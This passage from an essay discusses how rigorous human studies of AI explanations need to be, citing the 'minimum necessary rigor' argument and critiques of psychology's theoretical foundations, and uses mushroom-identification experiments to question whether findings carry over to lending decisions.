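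Psychologists have also questioned whether every study must meet the standards of their own laboratories. Gary Klein, Hoffman, Clancey and colleagues (2023) call for "minimum necessary rigor" when evaluating systems in which people and AI work together. They argue that an evaluation has to be efficient as well as convincing, and that testing a prototype shouldn't require a long series of large experiments.

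How much rigor a study needs depends on how its result will be used. If most of a dozen nurses misread a chart, the designers can replace it without a power analysis. A lender that wants to claim that its explanations reduce wrongful refusals needs a comparison large enough to detect the reduction, and a second one to confirm it. Developers in a hurry may decide that whatever the schedule allows is rigorous enough, so it would help to agree on the standard before seeing the results.

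Better experiments wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because psychology has its own weaknesses. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest warn in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the discipline has weak theoretical foundations and relies too much on testing for effects. A computer scientist who turns to psychology for a theory of explanation may find many experimental results but no agreed account of why they occurred.

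In the mushroom studies, for example, the team predicted that an explanation would be most useful if it looked reassuring when the AI was right and worrying when it was wrong. The third study supported this for pictures of similar mushrooms, but it doesn't follow that a loan officer would benefit from seeing similar applicants. A mushroom hunter can compare the cap and stem in two photographs, whereas two applicants with the same income and debt may differ in ways that no record shows. Without a theory of why similar cases help, the lender has to run its own experiment to find out whether this difference between mushrooms and applicants matters.
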